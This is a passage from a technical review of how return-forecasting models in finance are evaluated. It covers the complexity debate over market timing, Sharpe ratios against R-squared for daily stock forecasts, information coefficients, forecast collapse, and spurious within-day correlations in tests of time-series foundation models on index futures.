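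On data from 1926 to 2020, the most complex models have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 a year, and their alpha relative to holding the market has a t-statistic of 2.9, but Guo and Wachter note that their forecasts have a negative R-squared. The Sharpe ratio is about 0.115 a month, so $c$ is probably near 0.115 and the highest possible R-squared near 1.3%. Forecasts whose typical size is more than 23% of the typical monthly return would then do worse than always forecasting zero.

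Kelly, in an earlier talk also titled *The Virtue of Complexity*, reports that the strategy almost never bets on a falling market and cut its position close to zero before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. Kelly concludes that the model learns when to leave the market. Critics have challenged both how the gains were measured and the explanation for them.

### Disputes over how to measure the gains

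The features are random, so each draw gives a different model. Kelly and colleagues computed a Sharpe ratio for each of 1,000 draws and averaged the ratios. Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could earn an average of Sharpe ratios. Daniel Buncic (2025) averaged the forecasts across draws and then computed one Sharpe ratio. When he did this and added an intercept to the regression, the advantage of complex models disappeared.

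Averaging forecasts cancels the noise from the random draws, and small models have more of that noise to cancel. At 12,000 features, whether to average hardly matters because the draws give nearly identical forecasts. According to Nagel's (2025) *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging 1,000 small models produces one large model, so Buncic was not really testing simplicity. They have a point, but it makes "complexity" harder to define, since the number of parameters in each regression no longer measures it.

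The benchmark is also in dispute. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, add an intercept and compare the ridgeless model with the average return over the same 12 months:

| Period | R-squared against the 12-month average | Sharpe ratio, model | Sharpe ratio, 12-month average | Sharpe ratio, market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | −2% | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
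| 1975–2020 | −1% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1931–2020 | −1% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The "historical average" in this comparison covers only 12 months, so it is far noisier than Goyal and Welch's, which uses all past data. If monthly returns were independent, a 12-month average would have a squared error 8% higher than that of the true mean. An R-squared of −1% against the 12-month average therefore probably means an R-squared several percent below zero against the long-run mean. Both forecasts are poor by squared error, but both did well as trading signals before 1975.

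The model's Sharpe ratio over the whole period is lower than the market's, so its value depends on its alpha. The alpha has a t-statistic of 3.18 when the market is the only control and 1.46 when the 12-month-average strategy is added. The gap is partly a matter of measurement, since which controls are relevant depends on what the investor already holds, but it also raises the question of where the gains came from.

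### Disputes over the source of the gains

Nagel shows that when a regression has more parameters than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window. The weight on each past month depends on how similar the predictors were then to their values now. With thousands of random Fourier features, this similarity is close to a Gaussian kernel,

$$\exp\left(-2\,\lVert x_t - x_{t-j}\rVert^2\right),$$

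which is 1 when the 15 predictors are the same in both months and falls towards zero as they move apart.

With decades of data, this method would average the returns that followed earlier periods resembling the present. A 12-month window is too short to contain such periods. Most of the predictors move slowly, so the months most like the present are nearly always the last few. The forecast becomes an average of recent returns weighted toward the latest, which is a momentum rule. When the predictors are volatile, all the past months look less similar and their weights shrink, so the strategy also cuts its position in turbulent times. Nagel thinks this is why it left the market before recessions.

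To test this, Nagel builds the rule directly. The weights on the last 12 returns decline in a straight line, from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, and the whole forecast is divided by the average variance of the predictors. Performance is measured by the information ratio, which is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the return that the market does not explain:

| Strategy | Information ratio per year | t-statistic of alpha |
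|---|---|---|
| 12,000 features | 0.26 | 2.42 |
| Nagel's momentum rule | 0.39 | 3.68 |
| 12,000 features, after controlling for the momentum rule | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Nagel then adds an artificial component to the market's returns that makes them tend to reverse. A model that learned from the data would stop following momentum, but the 12,000-feature model continues to follow it and loses money, with an information ratio of −0.19. In another experiment, Nagel randomly flips the signs of the shocks to the predictors, which destroys most of the information in the shocks' direction but leaves the predictors' persistence and volatility intact. The information ratio falls only from 0.26 to 0.23.

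These experiments are strong evidence that the model does not learn momentum from its 12 months of data. They do not rule out that the predictors' volatility carries information about returns, because the sign flips preserve that volatility. Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, ran a placebo test with artificial predictors whose volatility was constant, and the strategy failed. Nagel replies that constant volatility removes the feature that makes the strategy work.

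Guo and colleagues attribute the gains to the missing intercept. Kelly and colleagues left it out because they considered the mean monthly return, 0.7%, close to zero. But they divide returns by recent volatility before fitting, and the mean of the scaled returns is 0.16, with a t-statistic of about 5. Many features barely change within a 12-month window, so they can act as an intercept and absorb the recent average return. When Guo and colleagues subtract each feature's mean to prevent this, the Sharpe ratio of the ridgeless model drops from 0.40 to 0.18.

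They also replace each window of features with one from a randomly chosen different period, so that the features cannot contain information about the returns. In 100 such trials, with the ridge penalty chosen from past data, the average Sharpe ratio is 0.43, the same as with the real features. Elmore and Strauss (2025) reach a similar conclusion for heavily penalised models, whose forecasts are 97.5% correlated with the average return over the past 12 months.

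Two other critiques concern how much any model could learn in this setting. Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) show that measurement errors in the predictors limit the benefit of complexity. Fallahgoul (2025) derives bounds implying that samples this small cannot reveal complex relationships.

Kelly and Malamud reply that the critiques have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the fitting method restrains the coefficients. Their further argument for omitting the intercept is that this keeps the model from learning the well-known momentum effect, whereas models with an intercept end up highly correlated with momentum strategies (summarised in the seminar slides *Virtue of Complexity*, 2025). They also object that Nagel's rule is an unfair benchmark because he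 designed it after seeing what the complex model did. This objection has less force against Guo and colleagues, whose 12-month average requires no knowledge of the complex model and explains its gains about as well.

Their theory does not depend on this example. As Nagel accepts, a large, well-restrained model can outperform a small one when there is a signal and enough data to find it. But the US market results with 12-month windows are weak evidence for this. Nearly all the gains came before the mid-1970s, and in the table above neither the model nor the 12-month average matched the market's Sharpe ratio after 1975.

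The data cannot show that the extra parameters add nothing, either. An information ratio of 0.10 remains after Nagel's control, and distinguishing it from zero with 80% probability would take almost 800 years of data.

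## Daily US stock returns: the same forecasts judged by error, direction and ranking

Forecasters of a single market get one new return a month to test their forecasts against, while forecasters of individual US stocks get about 3,000 a day. They can also profit from knowing which stocks will do better than others without knowing where the market is going. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) compares many forecasting models on 18 million next-day returns. One of the best has an R-squared of about zero and predicts the right sign 51% of the time, yet a portfolio built on its forecasts has a Sharpe ratio above 6 before trading costs.

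### One set of forecasts, three verdicts

Each model predicts a stock's next-day excess return using only that stock's excess returns over the last 5, 21, 252 or 512 trading days. For every test year from 2001 to 2023, Rahimikia and colleagues train the models on data from 1990 to the end of the previous year. They test on US-listed shares priced at $5 or more, excluding the smallest 5% of companies.

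Rahimikia and colleagues follow Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, in using zero as the benchmark for R-squared. A stock's historical mean is a poor benchmark because it is so noisy. By the $1/t$ rule from the equity premium, forecasting with a mean estimated from 60 months of returns gives a squared error about 1.7% higher than forecasting with the true mean, so a model with no skill could show a positive R-squared. They compute R-squared and directional accuracy over all stocks and days in a calendar year, then average the 23 yearly values with equal weight.

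To build the portfolios, they sort stocks by forecast at the end of each day and divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles. Each portfolio puts half its exposure into buying the top decile and half into shorting the bottom one, with equal weights within each, and changes its holdings daily.

The table compares CatBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, with three versions of Chronos, a foundation model from Amazon. Foundation models for time series are large neural networks trained on series from many fields and meant to forecast new series without further training. The off-the-shelf version had no training on the study's stock returns, the fine-tuned version had some training on them, and the version trained from scratch was trained only on US stock returns.

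| Model | R-squared, 5 days of history | R-squared, 512 days | Accuracy, 5 days | Accuracy, 512 days | Sharpe ratio, 5 days | Sharpe ratio, 512 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.03% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 5.70 | 6.39 |
| Chronos (Large), off the shelf | −46.86% | −1.37% | 48.7% | 51.0% | −3.99 | 2.92 |
| Chronos (Large), fine-tuned | −17.02% | −1.89% | 50.0% | 50.3% | −0.80 | −0.32 |
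| Chronos (Small), from scratch | −3.18% | −0.59% | 50.4% | 51.4% | −0.07 | 5.42 |

With 512 days of history, fine-tuning raises the squared error only slightly, but the portfolio's annual return drops from 20.2% to −0.9%. With 5 days, fine-tuning removes almost two thirds of the R-squared loss, but the portfolio still loses money. At 512 days, Chronos trained from scratch predicts the correct sign more often than CatBoost but has a lower R-squared and Sharpe ratio.

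The measures disagree even more for other models. Toto, another off-the-shelf foundation model, has an R-squared of −110.78% with 512 days of history, yet its Sharpe ratio of 6.10 is close to CatBoost's. A version of Google's TimesFM that Rahimikia and colleagues trained on global stock returns and company characteristics has a higher Sharpe ratio than CatBoost, 7.62, despite an R-squared of about −1.3%. CatBoost's squared error is lower than this model's, and the difference is statistically significant. The test, which also follows Gu and colleagues, averages the difference in squared errors across stocks each day and applies a Diebold-Mariano test to the daily averages. Each day therefore counts as one observation, even when thousands of stocks fall together.

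Off-the-shelf Chronos has a Sharpe ratio of −3.99, which is too far below zero to be bad luck over 23 years. Rahimikia and colleagues attribute it to forecasts that extend recent moves when daily returns tend to reverse. They do not flip the forecasts, because that would require knowing the right sign in advance. However, an investor could have learned the sign from the first few years with a rule like Guo and Wachter's, which reverses a position that has lost money so far. The off-the-shelf forecasts contain more usable information than the fine-tuned ones, although the two look equally useless by R-squared and directional accuracy.

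### Why the ordering can be good when the sizes are wrong

The portfolio depends only on the order of the forecasts each day. Adding 2% to every stock's forecast on Monday and multiplying every forecast by 10 on Tuesday would not change which stocks it holds. Squared error would rise greatly on both days, and nearly all of Monday's forecasts would be positive, whatever the market did.

The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how oversized the forecasts are. The arcsine rule converts accuracy into a correlation $c$, and the identity $R^2 = 2ck - k^2$ then gives the forecast scale $k$. With 512 days of history:

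| Model | Implied $c$ | Implied $k$ | Forecasts too large by a factor of | Best R-squared after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.036 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.13% |
| Chronos, off the shelf | 0.032 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.10% |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | 0.008 | 0.15 | 17 | 0.01% |
| Chronos, from scratch | 0.043 | 0.13 | 3 | 0.18% |

These figures assume that forecasts and returns are jointly normal with mean zero, which is only roughly true of stocks. They suggest that off-the-shelf and fine-tuned Chronos make forecasts of similar size, and that their portfolios differ because the forecasts contain different information. For Toto, an R-squared of −110.78% implies a $k$ of at least 1 for any small $c$, so its forecasts are about as large as the returns. The full-size forecasts for the stock indices were also about that large, and they needed 75% accuracy to beat zero.

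Jiao (2025), in *Foreign Signal Radar*, finds a similar pattern after training a separate model for each stock in the S&P 500 to forecast daily returns from 2012 to early 2022, using the past weekly returns of 47 foreign markets. A neural network has a positive R-squared for only 8% of the stocks, the lowest share of four methods. But buying the 5% of stocks with its highest forecasts and shorting the 5% with its lowest earns 5.77 basis points a day (a basis point is 0.01%), the most of the four. Gradient-boosted trees have a positive R-squared for 36% of stocks, the highest share, but earn the least, 3.80 basis points a day.

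The training loss can also make the measures disagree. Gu and colleagues train some of their models with a Huber loss, because squared error lets a few extreme returns dominate the fit. Rahimikia and colleagues use a Huber loss for their linear models. Their Huber regression predicts the right sign more than 51.8% of the time with every length of history, which is better than CatBoost, but its R-squared is lower. We would expect this from a loss that moves forecasts from the mean towards the median.

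### Small firms and volatile years

The measures also weight the same 18 million observations differently. Within a year, R-squared weights each observation by its squared return, so a stock that typically moves 6% a day counts nine times as much as one that moves 2%. Directional accuracy counts both equally. The portfolio excludes the middle 80% of stocks, and small, volatile companies are probably overrepresented in the extreme deciles.

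Results for the smallest and largest quarter of companies, with 512 days of history, show how much this matters:

| Model | R-squared, small | R-squared, large | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large | Sharpe ratio, small | Sharpe ratio, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | +0.59% | −0.28% | 52.4% | 51.0% | 12.69 | 0.16 |
| Chronos, off the shelf | −1.70% | −1.03% | 52.5% | 50.6% | 7.95 | −0.09 |
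| Chronos, from scratch | −0.15% | −0.84% | 53.2% | 50.8% | 10.99 | 0.82 |

CatBoost's overall R-squared is −0.03%, but it is positive for small companies and negative for large ones. Off-the-shelf Chronos has a lower R-squared on small companies than on large ones, yet small companies are the only ones it ranks well. Weighting stocks by market value lowers the Sharpe ratio to 0.32 for CatBoost and 1.04 for Chronos trained from scratch, which reverses the ranking of the models. An investor with too much money to trade small companies would therefore prefer Chronos trained from scratch, although CatBoost has the lower squared error even among large companies.

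Averaging R-squared by year can also give a different result from pooling all the days. Suppose a model has an R-squared of −4% in a calm year and +1% in a volatile year whose squared returns add up to four times as much. The pooled R-squared is zero, but the yearly average is −1.5%. Averaging by year stops 2008 from dominating the result, but it also gives quiet years as much weight as crisis years. The Sharpe ratio uses all the days together, so volatile years affect it more.

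### The information coefficient, day by day

The usual summary of ranking skill is the daily information coefficient. If $f_{i,t}$ is the forecast for stock $i$ and $r_{i,t+1}$ its next return, then

$$\text{IC}_t = \text{corr}_i(f_{i,t},\, r_{i,t+1}), \qquad \text{rank IC}_t = \text{corr}_i\big(\text{rank}(f_{i,t}),\, \text{rank}(r_{i,t+1})\big),$$

where the correlation runs across stocks on one day. Researchers then average over days. *X-Alpha* (2026), which uses AI to search for stock-picking signals, requires at least 20 stocks a day for this calculation. *The Label Horizon Paradox* (2026) reports both versions, because stock returns often contain outliers and a portfolio needs only a good ordering. *Vector-Quantized Discrete Latent Factors Meet Financial Priors* (2026) goes further and treats its model's output as a ranking score with no claim to be a return forecast, so an R-squared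 for that model would be meaningless.

Wan and colleagues point out that a single correlation pooled across all stocks and days measures something different from the daily IC. A model that predicted the market's direction perfectly and gave every stock almost the same forecast, with tiny random differences, would have a high pooled correlation but a daily IC of about zero, and a long-short portfolio based on its forecasts would earn nothing.

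The IC varies a lot from day to day, even when skill is constant. Zhang, Guo and Cao (2020), in *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models*, simulate normal returns with a known true IC. With a true IC of 0.05, which they consider very good, 95% of the measured values fall in the range from −0.22 to 0.33 for 50 stocks, −0.04 to 0.13 for 500, and 0.02 to 0.08 for 5,000. The fifth of stocks with the highest forecasts returns less than the fifth with the lowest in 38% of the simulations with 50 stocks, 16% with 500 and 0.1% with 5,000.

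Real ICs vary more than this because stocks do not move independently. If a model favours small companies, one bad day for small companies spoils thousands of forecasts at once. The ICIR, a common measure of stability, is the average IC divided by its standard deviation over time. *AlphaPROBE* (2026) likens it to a t-statistic, but the t-statistic is the ICIR multiplied by the square root of the number of days. If the daily ICs are independent, an ICIR of 0.2 over 250 days gives a t-statistic of 3.2.

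### From 51% accuracy to a Sharpe ratio of 6

CatBoost's accuracy of 51.16% implies a correlation of about 0.036. Positions in a single stock proportional to such forecasts would have an annualized Sharpe ratio of about $0.036\sqrt{252} \approx 0.6$.

For a portfolio of deciles, Zhang and colleagues' method gives the expected return. They show that for normal forecasts, the top fifth of stocks beats the bottom fifth by about 2.8 times the IC, measured in standard deviations of returns across stocks. The same calculation for deciles gives 3.5 times the IC, or 1.75 times after halving the exposure on each side. If returns on a typical day have a standard deviation of 3% across stocks, the portfolio should earn

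$$1.75 \times 0.036 \times 3\% \approx 0.19\%$$

a day, or about 48% a year. CatBoost's portfolio earned 47.0%. The match is closer than the method deserves, since a standard deviation of 2% would give only 32%, but it shows that 51% accuracy and a return of this size are compatible.

The remaining factor is diversification. Each decile holds about 310 stocks. If their returns were independent, the portfolio's standard deviation would be only about 0.12% a day, or 1.9% a year, and its Sharpe ratio would be about 25. The actual standard deviation was 7.35% a year, because stocks in the same decile share risks. The actual Sharpe ratio of 6.39 is about 11 times the single-stock figure, which is what 120 independent stocks would give. This is an example of the fundamental law of active management, that the Sharpe ratio is roughly the IC times the square root of the number of independent bets.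 Even with a Sharpe ratio of 6.39, the portfolio loses money on about a third of days, if its daily returns are roughly normal.

None of this raises R-squared, which averages over stocks and days without any credit for diversification.

### Trading costs

Rahimikia and colleagues present their Sharpe ratios as a comparison of models and not as returns an investor could earn. To show how sensitive the ratios are, they deduct 20 or 40 basis points a day from the value of every position. In a further scenario they charge about 21 basis points for smaller companies and 11 for larger ones. With 512 days of history, the Sharpe ratios are:

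| Model | No costs | 20 basis points | 40 basis points | Cost by company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 6.39 | −0.47 | −7.32 | 0.16 |
| Chronos, from scratch | 5.42 | −2.00 | −9.42 | −1.34 |
| TimesFM, global returns and company characteristics | 7.62 | −0.07 | −7.75 | 0.60 |
| TimesFM, global returns and artificial series | 7.07 | 0.06 | −6.95 | 0.71 |

A charge of 20 basis points a day adds up to 50.4% a year, slightly more than the CatBoost portfolio earned. The portfolio breaks even at about 18.6 basis points a day. The charge applies whether or not the portfolio trades a stock that day, so it overstates the cost of positions that last several days. But a one-day position requires a purchase and a sale, so the charge is 10 basis points per trade, which is not high for a small company. Short sellers also pay borrowing fees and cannot always find shares of small companies to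 borrow.

High gross Sharpe ratios are common for strategies of this kind. Rahimikia and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Nagel in which a daily strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners had a Sharpe ratio of 8.44. They also cite earlier work in which the largest profits from short-term reversals were smaller than the trading costs. The Sharpe ratios of all their own models fall towards the end of the test period. The forecasts probably do rank stocks, but part of the return they capture may be the reward for trading illiquid shares, which an investor would lose again in trading costs.

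### Forecasting the chance of beating the market

A model can also target the ranking more directly by forecasting the probability that a stock beats the market. He, Lv and Zhou (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing with Probability Forecasts*, do this for monthly US returns from 1987 to 2020, using 94 company characteristics. If the stock's return minus the market's is normal, then

$$P(\text{beats the market}) = \Phi(\text{IR}),$$

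where IR is the information ratio, the expected difference divided by its standard deviation. Ranking by probability is therefore the same as ranking by return per unit of risk. A stock that should beat the market by 1% with a standard deviation of 5% has a 58% chance of doing so. One that should beat it by 1.5% with a standard deviation of 15% has only a 54% chance, so it ranks lower by probability and higher by expected return.

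The stocks with the highest probabilities tend to have low volatility, so He and colleagues scale each decile to the same recent volatility before subtracting the bottom decile from the top. The Sharpe ratios range from 1.27 to 1.51, about the same as for return forecasts with the same adjustment. A plain logistic regression reaches 1.46. Combining the two kinds of forecast raises the Sharpe ratio to between 1.64 and 1.74, so each contains information the other lacks. These portfolios weight companies by market value and trade monthly, so their results are more relevant to a large investor than the daily ones.

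Directional accuracy barely reflects this skill. The models correctly predict whether a stock will beat the market about 54% of the time, but always predicting that it will lag would be right 53.6% of the time, because only 46.4% of monthly stock returns in the sample beat the market. The logistic regression's forecast probabilities of beating the market average 45.9% with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so roughly one in six is above 50%. Forecasts of 49% and 38% count as the same prediction when measuring accuracy, though the portfolio would probably leave out the first stock and short the second.

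The target also limits the effect of heavy tails. A stock that triples in a month counts the same as one that beats the market by 0.1%, so a few extreme returns cannot dominate the training. But the target leaves out how much a stock beats the market by, and a small number of very large winners accounts for much of the stock market's average return. This may be one reason return forecasts are still useful.

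### Forecast collapse

The fine-tuned Chronos's results are consistent with a failure that Wan and colleagues call forecast collapse. They forecast hourly returns for 1,000 US stocks and find that models trained on squared error make almost flat forecasts that also rank the stocks poorly. To find the cause, they train the same small neural network with three objectives: minimising squared error, maximising the IC, and minimising Calibrank, a combined loss equal to the squared error minus the average IC.

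| Training target | Size of forecasts relative to returns | Average IC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.00043 |
| IC | 25.3 | 0.124 | 0.42 |
| Both | 1.84 | 0.126 | 0.0014 |

"Size" is the standard deviation of the forecasts across stocks in each hour, divided by that of the returns. Training on the IC produces forecasts 25 times as large as the returns, because the IC does not depend on scale. It also nearly triples the IC, so the network can rank the stocks much better than it does when trained on squared error. The ratio of a long-short portfolio's average hourly return to its standard deviation rises from 0.052 with squared error to 0.143 with the IC and 0.170 with a version of the combined loss. These figures are before trading costs, and an hourly strategy has to trade even more than a daily one.

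The small size of the forecasts is only partly a fault, because forecasts should be small when little is predictable. Wan and colleagues show that the ideal forecast scale equals the correlation, so a model with an IC of 0.046 should make forecasts about 0.046 times as large as the returns. The actual ratio is 0.027, which is, if anything, too small. When Wan and colleagues forecast changes in trading volume for the same stocks, which are far more predictable, the network trained on squared error has an IC of 0.530 and makes forecasts 0.39 times as large as the target.

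The poor ranking is a real loss. Squared error scores each stock separately, so two models can have the same error on every stock even if one ranks the stocks better. Wan and colleagues construct an example with two stocks, where each forecast has a correlation of 0.3 with its own stock's return. The total squared error does not depend on the correlation between one stock's forecast and the other's return, but the average IC does. The average IC is 0.371 if that correlation is −0.25 and 0.032 if it is +0.25. With the positive correlation, a high forecast for one stock predicts a high return on the other almost as well, so it is little help in telling which will do better. A model that forecast the true conditional mean of every stock would rank them as well as possible, so the problem arises only because real models fall short of that.

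Wan and colleagues present the combined loss as a way to get good rankings at a sensible scale, and they aim for forecasts about as large as the returns. By their own result, forecasts with an IC of 0.126 should be only 0.126 times as large as the returns, so those in the bottom row of the table are about 15 times too large. Their squared error is more than three times that of the almost flat forecasts, and their R-squared against zero would be far below −100%. A simpler remedy is to train on the IC and then shrink the forecasts by a factor estimated on earlier data. With an IC of 0.124 and the ideal scale, R-squared within each hour would be about 1.5%, against roughly 0.2% for the network trained on squared error. This would work only if the scale of the raw forecasts stayed steady over time, and training on the IC does nothing to keep it steady.

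## Index futures: correlations that arise without forecasting skill

The stock forecasts that Rahimikia and colleagues tested often had negative R-squareds, but some ranked stocks well enough to earn money before costs. A high correlation can also appear when forecasts contain no information about returns. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) documents several ways this happens with Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. These contracts fix a price now for a later date, and traders use them to bet on the indexes almost around the clock.

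### An evaluation with the plan fixed in advance

Upadhyay tests five foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex) without further training. Each model receives the last 400 one-minute price records and forecasts the return over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes. Some additional tests use Kronos, a model pre-trained on financial price records.

The models receive the data in four forms: prices, log returns, log returns divided by recent volatility, and a "volume clock", in which a new record starts after a fixed number of contracts has traded. Five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets make 160 combinations, or cells.

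Upadhyay fixed the models, measures and pass rules before looking at the results on the last two parts of the data:

| Part | Nasdaq-100 period | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2018–2022 | Fitting simple comparison models |
| Validation | 2023–2024 | All development choices |
| Blind | January 2025 to 11 May 2026 (333 days) | Main test, opened once |
| Hold-out | 3 September to 30 October 2026 (39 days) | Final check |

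The S&P 500 data start in 2020, and their blind period ends on 16 April 2026, after 316 days.

The main measure is the ratio of the model's mean absolute error to that of the zero forecast,

$$\frac{\sum_t |r_t - f_t|}{\sum_t |r_t|},$$

so a value below 1 means that the model did better. Absolute error suits these forecasts, because each one is the median of the model's predicted distribution. For the 95% intervals, Upadhyay resamples whole trading days 1,000 times, which keeps together forecasts that share the same volatility or overlap in time.

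A cell counts as beating the zero forecast only if its ratio is at most 0.995 and the upper end of its interval is below 1. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal and the forecasts have the ideal size, the ratio is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the uncentred correlation, so a ratio of 0.995 requires a correlation of about 0.10. The useful daily forecaster in the one-year example, with a correlation of 0.05, would have a ratio of 0.9987 and fail this test.

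The choice of threshold did not matter, because the ratio's interval lay entirely above 1 in all 160 cells. The ratios ranged from 1.019 to 1.145 with prices as input and from 1.007 to 2.07 with the two kinds of returns. With the volume clock they reached 139, because the models had to forecast hundreds of steps ahead and TiRex became unstable. On the hold-out, where Upadhyay could not run the volume clock, all 120 remaining cells were also worse than the zero forecast, and the lowest ratio was 1.011. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) similarly finds that reliable improvements over the zero forecast are rare for individual US stocks.

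### Rescaling the forecasts

An error ratio above 1 could mean only that the forecasts are too large. Kronos-small, the version of Kronos that Upadhyay tests, makes 30-minute forecasts that vary about 1.5 times as much as the actual returns. If these forecasts were pure noise, and both they and the returns were normally distributed, the error ratio would be $\sqrt{1+1.5^2} \approx 1.8$. The actual ratio for the Nasdaq-100 is 1.72.

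To check whether the forecasts' size was the main problem, Upadhyay multiplied each return-based forecast on the validation data by the factor that minimised its squared error on those same data. No forecaster could have known this factor in advance. Even then, the best ratios fell only to between 0.9965 and 1.002, and none reached the 0.995 threshold. Some stayed above 1 because the factor minimises squared error and the ratio uses absolute error. The forecasts were too large, but correcting their size revealed almost no information about direction.

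A ridge regression on the same inputs had ratios of 0.994 to 1.002, and no foundation model improved on it in either the blind or the hold-out data.

The models also made forecasts of about the same size when Upadhyay gave them real price histories with the direction of each move chosen at random. The size of their forecasts therefore reflects how much the market has been moving, whether or not its direction is predictable.

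### Correlation of price levels

A forecast return implies a forecast price. On the validation data, the correlation between forecast and actual prices was above 0.9996 for every model and higher still for the zero forecast, which repeats the last price. For the Nasdaq-100 at 30 minutes, the correlation was 0.99991 for the zero forecast and ranged from 0.99969 to 0.99991 for the models.

These values are high because the index level changes a great deal over two years and very little in half an hour. If $S$ is the standard deviation of the price level over the sample and $s$ that of the 30-minute moves, the zero forecast's correlation is about

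$$1 - \frac{s^2}{2S^2}.$$

A value of 0.99991 implies that $s$ is about 1.3% of $S$. Adding random noise as large as the actual moves to the last price lowers the correlation only to 0.99982, although it raises the mean absolute error by about 41% if the moves are normal. A perfect forecast would have a correlation of 1, so the whole range from no information to perfect foresight lies between 0.99991 and 1. Correlating returns instead of prices removes the problem.

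### Ranking forecasts within one day

Upadhyay makes 12 forecasts of 30-minute returns each day, from 10:00 to 15:30. A natural way to measure ranking skill is to take the rank correlation between forecasts and realized returns within each day and average it over all days. For Kronos-small on the Nasdaq-100 validation data, this average is +0.188, which would be excellent if it reflected skill.

A trivial rule that forecasts the price will return to its average over the last 400 minutes does better, with a within-day rank correlation of +0.348 at 30 minutes and +0.604 at 120 minutes. Kronos-small's forecasts have a correlation of 0.857 with the rule's. When Upadhyay ranks the forecasts from all days together, the 30-minute rank correlation is −0.032 for Kronos-small and −0.026 for the rule.

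The within-day figures are high because of how the measure subtracts the daily averages. In the simplest case, the log price follows a random walk, $P_t = e_1 + \dots + e_t$, whose steps are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. At each of $n$ times in the day, a forecaster issues $f_t = -P_t$, which amounts to betting that a high price will fall. The outcome is the next step, $r_t = e_{t+1}$. The covariance within the day is

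$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t f_t r_t - \bar f\,\bar r.$$

The sum has an expected value of zero, because no forecast contains the step that follows it. The product of the averages does not:

$$E(\bar f\,\bar r) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_s\sum_t E(f_s r_t).$$

The forecast at time $s$ is $-(e_1 + \dots + e_s)$, so it contains the outcome $e_{t+1}$, with a minus sign, whenever $s$ is later than $t$. Each such pair contributes $-\sigma^2$ and every other pair contributes zero. There are $n(n-1)/2$ such pairs, so the expected covariance is

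$$0 - \left(-\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2(n-1)}{2n}.$$

Two forecasts a day are enough to show the cause. If the price rises after the first forecast, the second forecast is lower, so the first is the higher of the two and was followed by a rise. If the steps are symmetric around zero, the ranking is always right when the first move is larger in size than the second, and right half the time when it is smaller. The ranking is therefore right on three days out of four, and the average rank correlation is +0.5, even though nobody can predict the price. Heavy tails do not change this result.

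Nobody can trade on this pattern, because a trader at 10:00 would have to know whether the current forecast is high or low compared with the rest of the day's forecasts, and that depends on where the price goes next. The timing returns $f_t r_t$ average zero, so the numerator of the uncentred correlation does too.

The bias shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, because the forecasts spread out while the covariance approaches $\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by the expected standard deviations gives a correlation of roughly 0.34 for 12 forecasts and 0.08 for 250. So a year of daily forecasts that are lower when the price is high could have a noticeably positive Pearson correlation without any skill. Upadhyay points out that statisticians have long known this kind of bias from estimates of autocorrelation in short samples.

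The sign of the bias depends on the forecasting rule. A momentum rule, which predicts that the last hour's move will continue, has a negative expected covariance, so the within-day measure makes it look worse than a forecast with no skill.

### Randomising the signs of returns

A suitable null hypothesis for a within-day rank correlation has to include this bias. Upadhyay builds one by keeping the size of every one-minute return and choosing its sign at random. This preserves volatility clustering and extreme moves but removes any predictable direction. Upadhyay then rebuilds the price path, applies the forecasting rule to it and computes the within-day rank correlation, repeating the whole procedure 200 times.

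| Rule and horizon | Real returns | Random signs, average | Simulated normal random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert to the mean, 30 minutes | +0.348 | +0.331 | +0.303 |
| Revert to the mean, 120 minutes | +0.604 | +0.577 | +0.515 |
| Momentum, 30 minutes | −0.119 | −0.134 | −0.133 |
| Momentum, 120 minutes | −0.280 | −0.282 | −0.326 |

Random signs reproduce about 95% of the revert-to-the-mean rule's score. The simulated random walk reproduces only 85–87%, because it has constant volatility. Among the random-sign samples, 9% matched or exceeded the real score at 30 minutes and 6% did at 120 minutes, so the remaining 5% of the score could be luck or a small real effect.

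An ordinary permutation test would give the wrong answer here, because shuffling a day's forecasts against its returns breaks the link between each return and the later forecasts. The shuffled rank correlations then average zero, which makes +0.348 look overwhelmingly significant. A valid test has to regenerate the forecasts from each randomised price path. That is easy for a simple rule but takes a lot of compute for a large model, and Upadhyay's calibration covers only the simple rules. The evidence that Kronos-small's +0.188 has the same cause is that the model closely resembles the revert-to-the-mean rule and has a negative pooled rank correlation.

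*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole process of building a model, from preparing the data to choosing the final version. Nikolopoulos runs the complete process on artificial returns with no predictable mean, so any significant results point to a fault in the process. Some of the artificial data also include effects that are predictable but that a trader can't exploit, such as recorded prices bouncing between buyers' and sellers' quotes.

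The bias does not affect the main results in *Kronos* (2025), which introduced the model. For price forecasts, the paper correlates predicted and actual prices along a single forecast path. In Upadhyay's simulations, this measure averages about zero on a random walk. It is undefined for the zero forecast, whose path is flat, so it has no simple benchmark. For returns, the paper pools all samples within an asset class and data frequency.

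### A volatility gain that was already in the input

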